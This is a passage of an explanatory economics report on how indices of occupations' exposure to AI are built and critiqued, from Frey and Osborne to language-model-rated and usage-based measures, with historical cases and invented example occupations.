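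The divergence between heart surgeons and cardiologists is clearer in the procedures they perform than in jobs or pay. Heart surgeons remained among the best-paid doctors and moved towards valve surgery and other operations. US occupational statistics don't list heart surgeons separately, and have had a separate code for cardiologists only since 2018.

### Who gets the work, and whether anyone could have known

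Three advantages recur in these cases. An occupation may do the step just before or after the new task, its training may already cover most of what the task requires, or its members may deal with the customer and decide what happens next. Cardiologists had all three, so we can't tell from their success which mattered most. Leg artery treatment is a more useful comparison. Charles Dotter, a radiologist in Oregon, first widened a leg artery with a catheter in 1964, and radiologists did most of this work for years. But they relied on other doctors to send them patients. By the late 2000s, vascular surgeons, who saw patients in their own clinics, and cardiologists had learned the technique and taken over most of the work.

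| Work | Best prepared by training | Dealt with the customer | Who ended up with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page layout | Typesetters | Designers | Designers |
| Heart arteries | Cardiologists | Cardiologists | Cardiologists |
| Leg arteries | Radiologists | Vascular surgeons and cardiologists | Mostly vascular surgeons and cardiologists |
| Running the scanner at Suburban | Technologists | Neither group clearly | Technologists |

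In each of the first three rows, the occupation that controlled the customer won the new tasks, and in two of them the better-trained occupation lost. At Suburban, where there was no customer to control, training decided the outcome. This pattern makes sense if the missing skill can be learned in months, because a rival can then learn it faster than the skilled occupation can find its own customers. It would be less true of a skill that takes a decade to learn. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, especially since all were chosen because the work had a clear winner, and anyone filling in the table's other columns already knows who won.

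Official forecasts made beforehand give a stricter test. *Occupational employment projections through 1995* (Silvestri, Lukasiewicz and Einstein, 1983), published two years before PageMaker, projected that typesetters would fall from 104,000 in 1982 to 97,000 in 1995, and that commercial and graphic artists and designers would rise from 133,000 to 167,000. Both directions were right, but the projections relied on existing trends, since the software that moved the work did not yet exist. They probably underestimated the decline in typesetters. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic origin* has no separate line for typesetters in 1998, which in that survey generally means fewer than 50,000. The 1983 paper also projected that the number of typists would grow by 16%.

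Someone who asked in 2000 which occupation dealt with the customer might have made a better forecast for desktop publishers than the Bureau did, because desktop publishers usually laid out pages that others had commissioned and designed. The question is less useful for predicting how much work will move, or when. In 1980 it was reasonable to guess that cardiologists would do the angioplasties, but the share of all heart patients they would treat depended on the stent, which nobody had yet put into a coronary artery.

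Forecasts can also change what happens, because an occupation that expects to lose work can act on them. When doctors learned to replace heart valves through a catheter, surgeons had already lost bypass patients to stents. They took part in the new procedure from early on, and in 2012 Medicare agreed to pay for it only if a surgeon and a cardiologist both assessed the patient and took part. By 2019 US hospitals were replacing more aortic valves by catheter (about 73,000) than by open surgery (about 58,000), but surgeons had a role in the new procedure, as they had not with stents.

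## How AI exposure indices are built

The Bureau of Labor Statistics made its forecasts for typesetters and desktop publishers mainly by extending recent trends, whereas exposure indices start from the technology. Researchers judge what the technology can do, compare that with a description of each occupation, and turn the comparison into one number per occupation. They disagree about how best to judge what it can do, and some of the best-known scores describe technology that is now more than ten years old.

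### Experts, patents and abilities

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated how likely computers were to take over each of 702 US occupations. With a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations they were confident about as automatable or not. They then described every occupation by nine O\*NET scores for things machines found hard, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. A classifier, a program that learns to sort cases from labelled examples, used the scores and labels to estimate the probability that each of the 702 occupations was automatable. According to Osborne's slides on the method, they tested the classifier 100 times, each time training it on a random half of the 70 occupations and checking it on the other half. About 47% of US employment was in occupations with a probability above 0.7.

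The probability applies to a whole occupation, so a score of 0.6 doesn't mean that machines could do 60% of the tasks. The classifier also contradicted some of the labels. It gave restaurant servers a 94% chance of automation although the experts had labelled them safe, according to *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence* by American Action Forum, a US think tank. The think tank also objects that using only confident labels doesn't remove bias, because experts who agree can all be wrong in the same way. The objection is fair, and confident labels are also least useful for neighbouring occupations, where the difficulty is usually telling two similar jobs apart.

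*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (Webb, 2019) uses patents instead of expert opinion to measure exposure. Webb extracted verb-object pairs, such as "diagnose" and "disease", from the titles of AI patents and from O\*NET task descriptions. A task scores highly if its pairs are common in the patents. Each occupation's score is a weighted average over its tasks, which he converted to a rank from 1 to 100. Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt* puts the totals at 16,400 patents and 8,000 word pairs.

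Patents have dates, so Webb could apply the same method to software and industrial robots, which makes his index unusually useful for studying the past. But a patent shows only that someone wanted to protect an idea, which may never have worked or reached the market. The AI patents he used also predate ChatGPT, so they contain little about drafting text or writing code on request.

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans built their 2021 index from human abilities rather than tasks. They chose ten applications of AI that had made progress since 2010, including image recognition, translation and playing strategy games. They then asked online workers how closely each application related to each of the 52 abilities that O\*NET uses to describe occupations, such as written comprehension or arm strength. An ability's exposure is the sum of its ten ratings. An occupation's exposure is the average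 over its abilities, weighted by how important each one is to the job and how much of it the job needs.

Neighbouring occupations tend to use similar abilities, so they usually get similar scores on this index even if their daily tasks are quite different. All ten applications count equally, so progress in video games raises the scores as much as progress in language. Felten and colleagues published a variant for language models in 2023.

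The three indices measure different things, so it isn't surprising that they rank occupations differently. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison by Morgan Frank and co-authors in which individual indices were only weakly correlated, and some were negatively correlated.

### Rating every task

The most widely used index comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, most of whom worked at OpenAI. They took 19,265 task statements from O\*NET and asked whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a person needs for each one without lowering quality. Each task gets one of three labels:

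| Label | Meaning | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | The LLM can't halve the time, or would lower the quality | 0 |
| E1 | The LLM alone can halve the time | 1 |
| E2 | The LLM can halve the time only with extra software built on top of it | ½ |

An occupation's score, which they call β (beta), is then

β = (number of E1 tasks + ½ × number of E2 tasks) ÷ number of tasks

β counts each E2 task as half because someone must first invest in building the software it needs. Eloundou and colleagues also report a lower bound, α, which counts only E1 tasks, and an upper bound, ζ, which counts E1 and E2 tasks fully. In their main results, tasks that O\*NET marks as core to an occupation count twice as much as supplemental ones. Average β across occupations was about 0.3, and about 19% of US workers were in occupations where at least half the tasks were exposed.

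The time threshold makes the labels simple to apply but loses some information, since a task that AI speeds up by 40% counts as zero.

"GPTs are GPTs" uses two sets of labels for how exposed work is to LLMs, one from people and one from an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The human raters knew LLMs well but mostly did not work in the occupations they rated. They also labelled general work activities, often without knowing which occupation each belonged to. For example, casino cage workers and online merchants both "execute sales or other financial transactions", though one counts out cash and the other works entirely on a computer. Shared labels like this make neighbouring occupations look more alike than they are. GPT-4 labelled each task together with its occupation, which avoids the problem.

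### Counting what people use AI for

A task that AI could speed up may still go to a person, so some researchers now start from records of what people ask chatbots to do. In its March 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) introduced a measure called "observed exposure", which it built from work-related use of its Claude models in August and November 2025. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, set out the formula. A task scores zero unless it meets two conditions:

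- Anthropic found at least 100 uses of Claude for it.
- Eloundou and colleagues' index rates it at ½ or 1.

A task that meets both criteria scores between ½ and 1, and scores higher if people hand it over to Claude completely than if they work through it with Claude. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by Claude's estimates of how much time each task takes.

The second condition makes the measure depend on judgments from 2023. A task that GPT-4 labelled E0 that year scores zero, however often people now use Claude for it. Anthropic found that the older index had rated 97% of the tasks people brought to Claude as feasible, so the condition excludes few of them. Most feasible tasks fail the first condition. Authorising drug refills, for example, has the highest rating in the older index, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it.

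Microsoft has a similar index, described in *Working with AI* (2025). Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues matched about 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's chatbot, Bing Copilot, to O\*NET work activities. They separated what the user was trying to do from what the chatbot did, since someone who asks how to fix a printer gets advice but still does the repair.

Both companies see only their own customers. Yin and Ogut (2026) calculate in *Who Uses AI?* that people in computer and mathematical occupations, who make up 3.4% of US employment, account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of business use. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of employment but account for 0.7% of conversations. A low observed score can therefore mean that AI is little help with the work, or that the people who do it use another product or none. The scores also change when a company's customers change.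 Anthropic released five waves of data between December 2024 and February 2026, and in that time it launched a coding tool, changed its prices and signed up many more businesses.

### Two occupations that score 0.6

The expertise model predicts opposite changes in pay depending on whether a machine does the skilled tasks or the simple ones. An average of task ratings can't distinguish these two cases. The invented occupations below have ten tasks each, listed from simplest to hardest.

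| | Tax preparer | Label | Building inspector | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Greet clients | E0 | Write appointment letters | E1 |
| 2 | Hand back paper records | E0 | Summarise complaints | E1 |
| 3 | Witness signatures | E0 | Fill in standard notices | E1 |
| 4 | Match receipts to bank records | E2 | Draft reports from notes | E1 |
| 5 | Enter figures in the tax system | E2 | Look up building rules | E1 |
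| 6 | Explain forms to clients | E1 | Check plans against past permits | E2 |
| 7 | Write to the tax office about errors | E1 | Estimate repair costs from past jobs | E2 |
| 8 | Work out which deductions apply | E1 | Test wiring on site | E0 |
| 9 | Compare ways to declare income | E1 | Judge whether a cracked beam is safe | E0 |
| 10 | Research unusual points of law | E1 | Trace a hidden leak | E0 |

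Each occupation has five E1 tasks and two E2 tasks out of ten, so both have a β of (5 + ½ × 2) ÷ 10 = 0.6. Both also have a lower bound of 0.5 and an upper bound of 0.7, so their scores stay equal whatever weight E2 tasks get.

If AI takes over all the E1 tasks, the hardest task left for the tax preparer is entering figures. Many more people could do that, so Autor and Thompson's model predicts lower pay and more newcomers. The inspector still has to trace leaks and judge beams, so nobody new qualifies, and the time saved on paperwork goes into work that few people can do. The model predicts that inspectors will earn more and make up a smaller share of all jobs.

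Counting core tasks double can separate the two scores. For example, if O\*NET had marked the three simplest tasks in each occupation as supplemental, the tax preparer would score 0.71 and the inspector 0.53. But O\*NET chooses core tasks by their relevance and importance to the job, and a simple task can be just as important as a hard one, so the double weight doesn't necessarily go to the harder tasks.

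### What the average assumes

Averaging the labels treats every exposed task as saving the same amount of work, regardless of what happens to the other tasks. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, point out that this may wrongly imply a linear production process. In the chains of tasks that Demirer and colleagues studied, AI saves more time when the steps it does are consecutive, and in Gans and Goldfarb's model, automating one task raises the value of the rest. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks depend on others, and that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if a list of tasks isn't a valid picture of how people work.

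A plain average also gives a task done once a year as much weight as one that fills most of the week. If the building inspector spent 70% of the time on the three site tasks and split the rest equally among the other seven, exposure would fall from 0.6 to about 0.26. Eloundou and colleagues think barbers may come out as fairly exposed because tasks aren't weighted by importance, though weighting by O\*NET's importance ratings made little difference to their overall results.

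Better weights are hard to find. Anthropic relies on a model's guesses about how much time tasks take. Mouchel and colleagues use O\*NET's surveys of how often workers do each task. These at least come from people who do the job, but a daily task may take only five minutes.

### One score per code

Each index gives one score to each occupation in the official classification, so it can't separate two occupations that share a code. Interpreters and translators share a code, and the human raters in Eloundou and colleagues' study gave it an α of 76.5%, the highest of any occupation, and a β of 82.4%. If translators alone would score 0.95 and interpreters 0.65, a list with equal numbers of tasks from each would score 0.80, which is too low for translators and too high for interpreters. Tomlinson and colleagues also give the two a single score. The International Labour Organization (ILO) publishes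 an index for use in other countries, but it relies on an international classification that also groups interpreters with translators.

A researcher could sort the task statements for interpreters and translators by hand into spoken and written work and score the two groups separately. But US data on jobs and pay also combine the two occupations, so there would be no separate outcomes to compare with the scores. Airline pilots and flight engineers are combined in the same way, and GPT-4's 96% rating for court reporters partly reflects the work of live captioners, who share their occupation code.

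O\*NET has finer categories for some occupations, but workers within one category still differ. A hospital interpreter and a conference interpreter would get the same score, as would a junior and a senior accountant.

### Same tasks, different raters

Scores also depend on who or what does the rating. In the original study, human raters and GPT-4 gave the same label to about 66% of tasks. When Eloundou and colleagues slightly reworded the instructions, GPT-4 gave the same label as before to only 76% of tasks. The average scores were still close, at 0.30 for the human raters and 0.34 for GPT-4, partly because the researchers had adjusted GPT-4's instructions to match a sample of their own labels.

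Newer models agree much less about average exposure. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the same rubric and tasks to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, and some pairs of models agreed on as few as 57% of the labels. As a result, some estimates of AI's effect on employment changed sign depending on which model did the rating.

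| | Lowest rating | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Average exposure across occupations | 14% | 51% |
| Share of occupations at high risk | 3% | 51% |
| Exposure of economists | 10% (GPT-4) | 80% (Claude) |

The second row comes from Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, and the third from the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*, which puts GPT-5's score for economists at just over 50%. Better AI would explain a rise in scores between 2023 and 2025, but not such large differences between three models released within months of one another. The models probably make different assumptions about how much "extra software" is available and how much quality a buyer would insist on. Lund and colleagues report that the models' scores differed most for supervisors and for jobs that combine mental and physical work, and differed less for purely physical or purely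 linguistic work.

The replication shows that this rubric is unstable, but other ways of asking models for ratings can be more stable. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) had three models rate how easily developers could train AI to do each task by trial and error. Each model gave zero to tasks it judged physical and rated the rest on eight scales. The main model's occupation scores had a correlation of about 0.97 with those of each other model. Some of that agreement is easy to achieve, since about 44% of tasks scored zero for being physical. Averaging eight ratings also cancels out some errors that a single label would keep. But models trained on similar text can still make the same mistakes.

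Another option is to ask the people who do the work. For the ILO's index, 1,640 workers rated the automation potential of 2,861 tasks from a Polish list of almost 30,000. Experts reviewed the ratings, and the researchers trained a model on them to score the remaining tasks. Workers know what their tasks involve, but they may know less about what AI can do, and they have reasons to hope it can't do their job.

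### An index built with seven models

Mouchel and colleagues at MIT tried to reduce the dependence on one rater. In an earlier paper, *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), they found that changing only a model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, altered more than 20% of its labels. When they gave the model news articles and research abstracts about AI's abilities, and facts about working conditions, the figure fell below 1.6%.

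Mouchel and colleagues' November 2026 index uses seven models from six developers, all of which anyone can download and run. Each model receives the evidence, divides a task into steps and labels it by the step that takes up the most time, so a small step that AI can do no longer makes the whole task count as exposed. Average scores still ranged from 0.205 to 0.369 across the seven models, a 1.8-fold spread. The researchers published one version that averages the models equally and another that weights them to match observed use of Claude. The weighted version gives about half the weight to Qwen3, the model with the lowest scores, because 92% of the tasks had no recorded use of Claude and the lowest scores therefore fitted best.

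The result depends heavily on how much weight E2 tasks get. This table shows how many US workers are in occupations with a score above 0.5.

| Credit for E2 tasks | 2023 index | 2026 index, equal weights | 2026 index, matched to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

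GPT-4 classified 41% of tasks as needing extra software or the ability to process images, while the newer models classified only 12% to 24% that way. Whether exposure seems to have risen or fallen since 2023 therefore depends on how much weight the index gives to software that hasn't been built yet. The right weight depends on what the index is for, so more data on AI can't settle it. Someone planning next year's retraining courses might give such software no weight, while someone advising a school leaver might give it full weight.

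Some occupations' scores changed a lot. In the version matched to Claude use, court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, probably because their main task happens live and in person, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. These changes combine the effects of a new rubric, new raters and better AI, which can't be separated using the index. Mouchel and colleagues also had no independent human check on the final labels.

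### Which version is current

The older indices remain in use. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (November 2026), a study of working conditions, relies on Felten, Raj and Seamans's 2021 data and GPT-4's ratings from 2023.

| Index | Technology it covers | Date of the evidence | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Computers and robots that experts could foresee | 2013 | Journal article, 2017 |
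| Webb | AI in patents | Before 2020 | Revised January 2020 |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Ten AI applications | 2010s | 2021, with a language-model variant from 2023 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | LLMs and software built on them | Early 2023 | Journal article, 2024 |
| Tomlinson and colleagues (Microsoft) | Bing Copilot | 2024 | 2025 |
| Anthropic | Claude | August and November 2025 | March 2026 |
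| Mouchel and colleagues | AI agents that can browse and use office software | January 2025 to June 2026 | November 2026 |

An index published later doesn't always have newer scores. *The future of employment* (2017), the journal version of Frey and Osborne's 2013 paper, covers the same 702 occupations with the same method.

If researchers update an index by running the old rubric on a new model, any change in scores caused by the new rater would look like a change in AI. Mouchel and colleagues plan regular releases and keep the earlier ones, so that researchers can compare scores task by task. If they use the same seven models each time, the raters will stay constant, but those models will be rating AI systems increasingly more capable than themselves.

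## Indices that adjust for complementarity, rules and adaptability

Whoever rates the tasks, most exposure indices measure only what AI can do. The fate of neighbouring occupations has also depended on demand, on the expertise of the automated tasks, on bundling, rules and trust, and on who gets the new tasks. Since 2023 several groups have tried to add some of these factors to exposure, or have published a second score to read beside it:

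- Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, a study from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), lower an occupation's exposure where they expect AI to assist people instead of replacing them.
- The International Labour Organization (ILO) sorts occupations into gradients of exposure.
- Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked workers which of their tasks they wanted AI to take over.
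- Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, estimated how well workers could cope with losing their jobs.
- Gao and Huang (2026) rated how risky it would be for a business to automate each work activity, as *The atomic structure of work* (2026) describes.
- OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework* combines exposure with demand elasticity and the need for a human worker.

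In the table below, "yes" means the score has an input for the factor itself, and "stand-in" means it has an input that resembles the factor. "Mixed in" means the factor affects the score by affecting how people use AI, but nobody can separate its effect from other influences.

| Index | Demand | Expertise | Bundling | Rules | Trust | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | No | No | No | No | No | No |
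| Webb | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Eloundou and colleagues | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Mouchel and colleagues | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Microsoft | No | No | No | Mixed in | Mixed in | No |
| Anthropic | No | No | No | Mixed in | Mixed in | No |
| IMF | No | Stand-in | No | Stand-in | Stand-in | No |
| ILO | No | No | Stand-in | No | No | No |
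| Shao and colleagues | No | Stand-in | No | No | Stand-in | No |
| Manning and Aguirre | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Gao and Huang | No | No | No | Stand-in | Stand-in | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | No | Stand-in | Stand-in | No |

The first five rows are empty because those researchers set out to measure technical feasibility, using expert labels, patents, abilities or task ratings. Frey and Osborne did use O\*NET scores for persuasion and originality, but because machines were bad at both, not because customers wanted a person. Mouchel and colleagues gave their models facts about working conditions, but still had them label what AI could do. Exposure measures also have no link to prices, wages or costs, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out.

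The two indices that count chatbot use are harder to classify, because their scores fall when a hospital bans chatbots or a lawyer distrusts them, but also when the tool is poor or workers have never tried it. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, call Anthropic's version a measure of displacement risk, which goes further than records of use can support.

No index has an input for new tasks, because all of them start from the tasks or abilities of existing occupations. O\*NET adds new tasks, but slowly. Lund and colleagues note that it still has no separate category for the data workers whose labour AI systems depend on.

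### How the IMF discounts exposure

Pizzinelli and colleagues start from the index by Felten, Raj and Seamans. They give each occupation a score, θ (theta), for its potential complementarity, meaning how likely AI is to support its workers instead of replacing them. They then reduce its exposure:

adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (θ − 0.31))

Hand cutters and trimmers have the lowest θ of any occupation, 0.31, so their exposure stays the same. The median occupation has a θ of 0.58 and loses 27% of its exposure. Oral and maxillofacial surgeons have the highest θ, 0.78, and lose 47%.

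To calculate θ, the researchers used 11 of the 57 "work contexts" that O\*NET rates from 0 to 100, along with O\*NET's job zone, a five-step grade for the education, training and experience an occupation needs. They grouped these into six components, averaged the ratings within each, then averaged the six.

| Component | O\*NET ratings | Why it should favour people |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Face-to-face discussions; public speaking | Society may want people to persuade and explain |
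| Responsibility | Responsibility for other workers' results; for others' health and safety | Someone must answer for the outcome |
| Physical conditions | Work outdoors; physical proximity to others | AI would need advanced, costly machinery |
| Criticality | Consequence of error; freedom to decide; frequency of decisions | Society may insist on human oversight |
| Routine | Degree of automation (reversed); freedom to set one's own tasks | Unstructured work is harder to codify |
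| Skills | Job zone | Long training leaves room to teach the use of AI |

Lawyers and telemarketers have about the same exposure before the adjustment for complementarity. Afterwards telemarketers score much higher, because their complementarity (θ) is very low. Managers and clerical workers, who often share an office, also have similar exposure before the adjustment. Afterwards clerical workers have the highest exposure of any broad group, while managers' exposure falls.

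The adjustment distinguishes much less between closer neighbours. Pizzinelli and colleagues found that complementarity varies little among clerical occupations, so tellers, secretaries and accounting clerks should all get similar reductions in exposure. Pilots and flight engineers, who share an occupational code, would get the same reduction. The paper plots individual occupations without listing their scores, so the example below applies the formula to an invented pair resembling medical transcriptionists and court reporters, both with an initial exposure of 0.80.

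| | Records typist | Hearing recorder |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | 35 | 60 |
| Responsibility | 30 | 40 |
| Physical conditions | 25 | 30 |
| Criticality | 50 | 60 |
| Routine | 55 | 60 |
| Skills | 40 | 60 |
| θ | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Exposure before adjustment | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Exposure after adjustment | 0.73 | 0.63 |

The formula rates the hearing recorder as safer. But if the state stopped requiring a certified recorder at hearings, none of the twelve ratings would have to change, and the score would stay at 0.63.

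The weights are also questionable. Consequence of error is one of three ratings in one of six components, so it makes up an eighteenth of θ. All else equal, an occupation where mistakes are rated most serious gets a discount only 5.6 percentage points larger than one where they don't matter. Moving from the lowest job zone to the highest adds 13.3 points to the discount.

Job zone also affects the overall relationship between exposure and complementarity. With all six components, more exposed occupations have slightly higher complementarity (a correlation of 0.17), but without job zone the correlation is −0.21. Pizzinelli and colleagues argue that no single component drives their results, since dropping job zone would move only professionals much in the ranking of broad groups. But the index is best known for rating professionals as protected, and that result rests heavily on the assumption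 that long training helps people learn to use AI.

### Whether the ratings measure rules and trust

For the most part, the job ratings in these indices only resemble legal requirements. The rating for responsibility for results, for example, measures responsibility for other workers' results. A court reporter who certifies her own transcript could therefore score low on it, although an appeal court relies on her certificate. A warehouse supervisor would score high, although there may be no law requiring one.

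The amount of face-to-face contact in a job is a poor guide to whether customers want that contact. O\*NET measures how often the job involves discussions with individuals or teams, so a programmer with a daily team meeting can score high without ever seeing a customer. Many bank tellers spent all day with customers, but those customers stopped coming once they could deposit cheques by phone.

Consequence of error comes closest, because one reason people pay for a human expert is that mistakes can be serious. But that is a reason to choose whichever makes fewer mistakes, and that may be the machine. Airlines replaced flight engineers with automatic systems even though an error could kill everyone on board.

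The gap is widest for rules. None of O\*NET's 57 work contexts covers licences, minimum crew sizes or signatures that make a document valid. Researchers could get licensing requirements from official lists, but they would have to find staffing minimums and certification rules by reading regulations, court rules and union contracts.

Pizzinelli and colleagues note that societies may become either more or less willing to leave serious decisions to AI. They therefore test a version of their index that multiplies (θ − 0.31) by a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of one half reduces the surgeons' discount from 47% to about 24%. The weight is the same for every occupation, but rules usually change for one occupation at a time, as they did for flight engineers but not for second pilots.

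The researchers also leave out links between occupations. In their example, if AI lets a manager supervise more people, demand for those people could rise even though AI does none of their work.

### The ILO's gradients

The ILO's approach uses the spread of task scores as well as their average. Its 2023 index, as Pizzinelli and colleagues explain, classed an occupation as open to automation if its tasks had a high average score and a small spread. An occupation with a low average and a large spread had potential for "augmentation", meaning that AI would help with some tasks and leave the rest to people.

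Two occupations can both average 0.6 if every task in the first scores 0.6, while in the second six tasks out of ten score 1 and four score 0. No task in the first is out of AI's reach, but workers in the second keep four tasks that AI can't do. The spread of task scores is therefore a reasonable stand-in for bundling, and it fits the finding by Hampole and colleagues that an occupation did better when its exposure was concentrated in a few tasks. But the spread shows only that some tasks remain, not whether an employer could give them to someone else.

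The 2023 rule doesn't measure expertise either. It would put the invented tax preparer and building inspector from the previous section in the same class because their averages and spreads are identical, even though AI automates the hard tasks in one job and the easy tasks in the other.

The 2025 index has four gradients of exposure, which rank occupations by how automatable their tasks are. Below them are two more categories, "minimal exposure" and "not exposed" (chart by Gmyrek, *Occupational exposure to Generative AI*). About 25% of the world's workers are in occupations with some exposure, and 3.3% are in the top gradient (Párraga Pérez, 2025, *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*). Clerical occupations are among the most exposed. Categories this broad are useful for comparing countries, but many neighbouring occupations will fall into the same one.

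### What workers want

Shao and colleagues surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025, covering 844 computer-based tasks. Workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted an AI system to do each task entirely for them, after considering whether they enjoyed the task and whether they feared for their job. 52 AI experts rated how well AI could already do the same tasks. Together, the two sets of ratings sort the tasks into four zones.

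| | Workers want AI to do the task | Workers don't |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do it | Green light | Red light |
| AI can't do it yet | Research opportunity | Low priority |

Workers favoured automating 46% of the tasks, mostly to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media they favoured automating only 17%. Workers' preferences were only weakly correlated with what AI could do (0.17). When asked how they imagined using AI, 28% of workers voiced worries, and 45% of those workers doubted its accuracy or reliability.

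Workers and experts also rated how much a person needs to be involved in each task, from H1 (AI does it alone) to H5 (AI can't function without continuous human involvement). The researchers prompted workers to consider how much expertise and personal contact the task needs, so the scale partly reflects both. For 47.5% of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. The experts rated the tasks of computer programmers, travel agents and proofreaders mostly H1, but those of information technology project managers mostly H4, even though programmers and project managers often work on the same software. The experts agreed with one another only moderately, at about 0.5 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

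Lund and colleagues argue that a score that ignores workers' wishes will overstate displacement wherever workers control how they do their jobs. Cardiologists had that control because they could decide which treatment to recommend, but typists couldn't stop managers from typing their own letters. The survey doesn't record who makes the decision, and it leaves out employers and customers, whose trust in AI matters more to whether a job survives. Some workers may also have understated their interest in automation to protect their jobs.

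### How well workers could cope

Manning and Aguirre's index concerns what would happen to workers after they lost a job, and it doesn't estimate whether they would lose it. They call this adaptive capacity and measure it for 356 US occupations, which cover about 96% of workers. It has four parts:

- **Savings:** the median worker's wealth, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles and subtracting unsecured debts.
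- **Transferable skills:** how similar the occupation's skills are to those of other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones.
- **Location:** how dense employment is in the places where the occupation's workers live.
- **Age:** the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

They put the four on a common scale, average them with equal weights, and convert the result to a percentile. A score of 75% means the average worker in the occupation is better placed than 75% of US workers. They measure exposure with Eloundou and colleagues' β.

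| Occupation | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Legal secretaries | 75% | 37% |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23% |
| Other secretaries, except executive | 59% | 14% |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29% |
| Web developers | 64% | 97% |

Exposure and adaptive capacity tend to rise together (a correlation of 0.50), mainly because workers in exposed occupations have more savings. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity. Another 6.1 million, mostly in clerical and administrative work, are in occupations with both high exposure and very low capacity.

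This score can't forecast which neighbouring occupation will shrink. Legal secretaries have more adaptive capacity than medical secretaries, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics has projected fewer legal secretaries and more medical ones. The index does include official growth forecasts, but for the jobs workers might move into, not the ones they would leave. It is mainly useful for deciding who would need help. Even there, individuals differ widely from their occupation's average, and Manning and Aguirre warn that AI could also change the jobs that displaced workers would turn to.

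### Adding risk and demand in 2026

Gao and Huang treat barriers to automation differently from the IMF. Four language models rated AI's technical ability to do each detailed work activity in O\*NET on a scale from 0 to 3. Each activity also has a business-risk rating from 1 to 5, which covers liability, compliance and physical safety. The two ratings combine into a score of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 1. A high enough risk rating sets the score to zero, however capable AI is. Gao and Huang had 31 experts review a sample of 100 activities to calibrate the ratings.

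A veto describes some rules better than the IMF's average does. If the law requires a person to be present for the whole hour, that person is needed even if the work is routine and takes little training. But a veto is too strong for a rule that only requires a person to check and certify the result. In the earlier example, where software drafts a record and a person checks it, the person's hours fell by three-quarters although the rule stayed in force.

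Rating activities instead of occupations is also a problem, because a rule often applies to only one of the occupations that share an activity. A single risk rating for typing up speech, for example, would be wrong for either court reporters or medical transcriptionists.

OpenAI's framework accounts for demand more fully than the others. It combines technical exposure with "human necessity" and the elasticity of demand, and covers more than 900 occupations and 153.7 million jobs, 99.7% of US employment. OpenAI presents it as a guide to where AI may affect jobs first in the short run, and checked it against data on how people use ChatGPT. Those data can show where people use AI, but not whether the elasticities are right. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in how people see AI's effect on jobs.

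Including elasticity improves an index because two equally exposed occupations can then get different results if they serve different markets. But researchers have direct data on prices and quantities for few occupations, so elasticities for 900 of them must rest largely on judgement or on broad industry estimates. Elasticity also can't separate neighbouring occupations that share a product, such as pilots and flight engineers. Their outcomes depend heavily on whether the job needs a person, and a single rating of that need can't distinguish a legal requirement, which a legislature can end quickly, from a customer's preference.

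## What the indices say about the historical pairs

An index that leaves out demand, rules and trust could still rank two neighbouring occupations correctly if their outcomes ultimately depended on how many of their tasks a machine could do. Job counts from the years after an index was published are one way to check this.

### What a fair test requires

An index for language models cannot be tested on the ATM, because the two technologies do different tasks. Eloundou and colleagues asked whether a chatbot could halve the time a task takes, while an ATM dispenses cash. If tellers scored higher than loan officers on their index, the match with history would be a coincidence. Lund and colleagues also point out that a static score records what one AI system could do at one date.

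An index's date matters as much as the technology it covers. When Frey and Osborne's experts labelled occupations in 2013, they knew that most typing jobs had gone. If the resulting scores match what happened to occupations in the 1980s and 1990s, that may reflect hindsight, so only events after 2013 can test the scores as forecasts. The years since ChatGPT provide the first fair test of indices for language models.

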